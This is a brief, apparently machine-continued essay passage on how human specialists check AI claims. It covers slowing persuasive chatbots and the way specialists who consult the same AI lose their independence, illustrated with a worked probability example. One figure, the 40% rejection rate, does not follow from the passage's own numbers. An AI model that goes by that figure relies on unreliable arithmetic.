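Independent specialists can catch errors that the user and the model both miss, but they can't keep up with a chatbot if every conversation contains dozens of claims. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, coaching the debaters didn't remove the AI's lead, but slowing the AI down and shortening its messages did. Developers could do the same where persuasion is a concern, though this would be worse for users who want a long answer quickly.

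Specialists may also stop being independent if they use the same AI. Suppose the AI and the specialists each assert 80% of the true claims in a field and 10% of the false ones. A specialist who works independently is 8 times as likely to agree with the AI when its claim is true as when it is false. If half of all specialists repeat what the AI says, and the patient can't tell which ones, a specialist is only about 1.6 times as likely to agree when the claim is true.

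A specialist's disagreement is still worth as much as before, because only a specialist who worked independently would disagree. But specialists would object half as often, and would reject only 40% of the AI's false claims. A patient who wants a second opinion on what the AI told him should therefore ask his doctor whether she has consulted the AI too.
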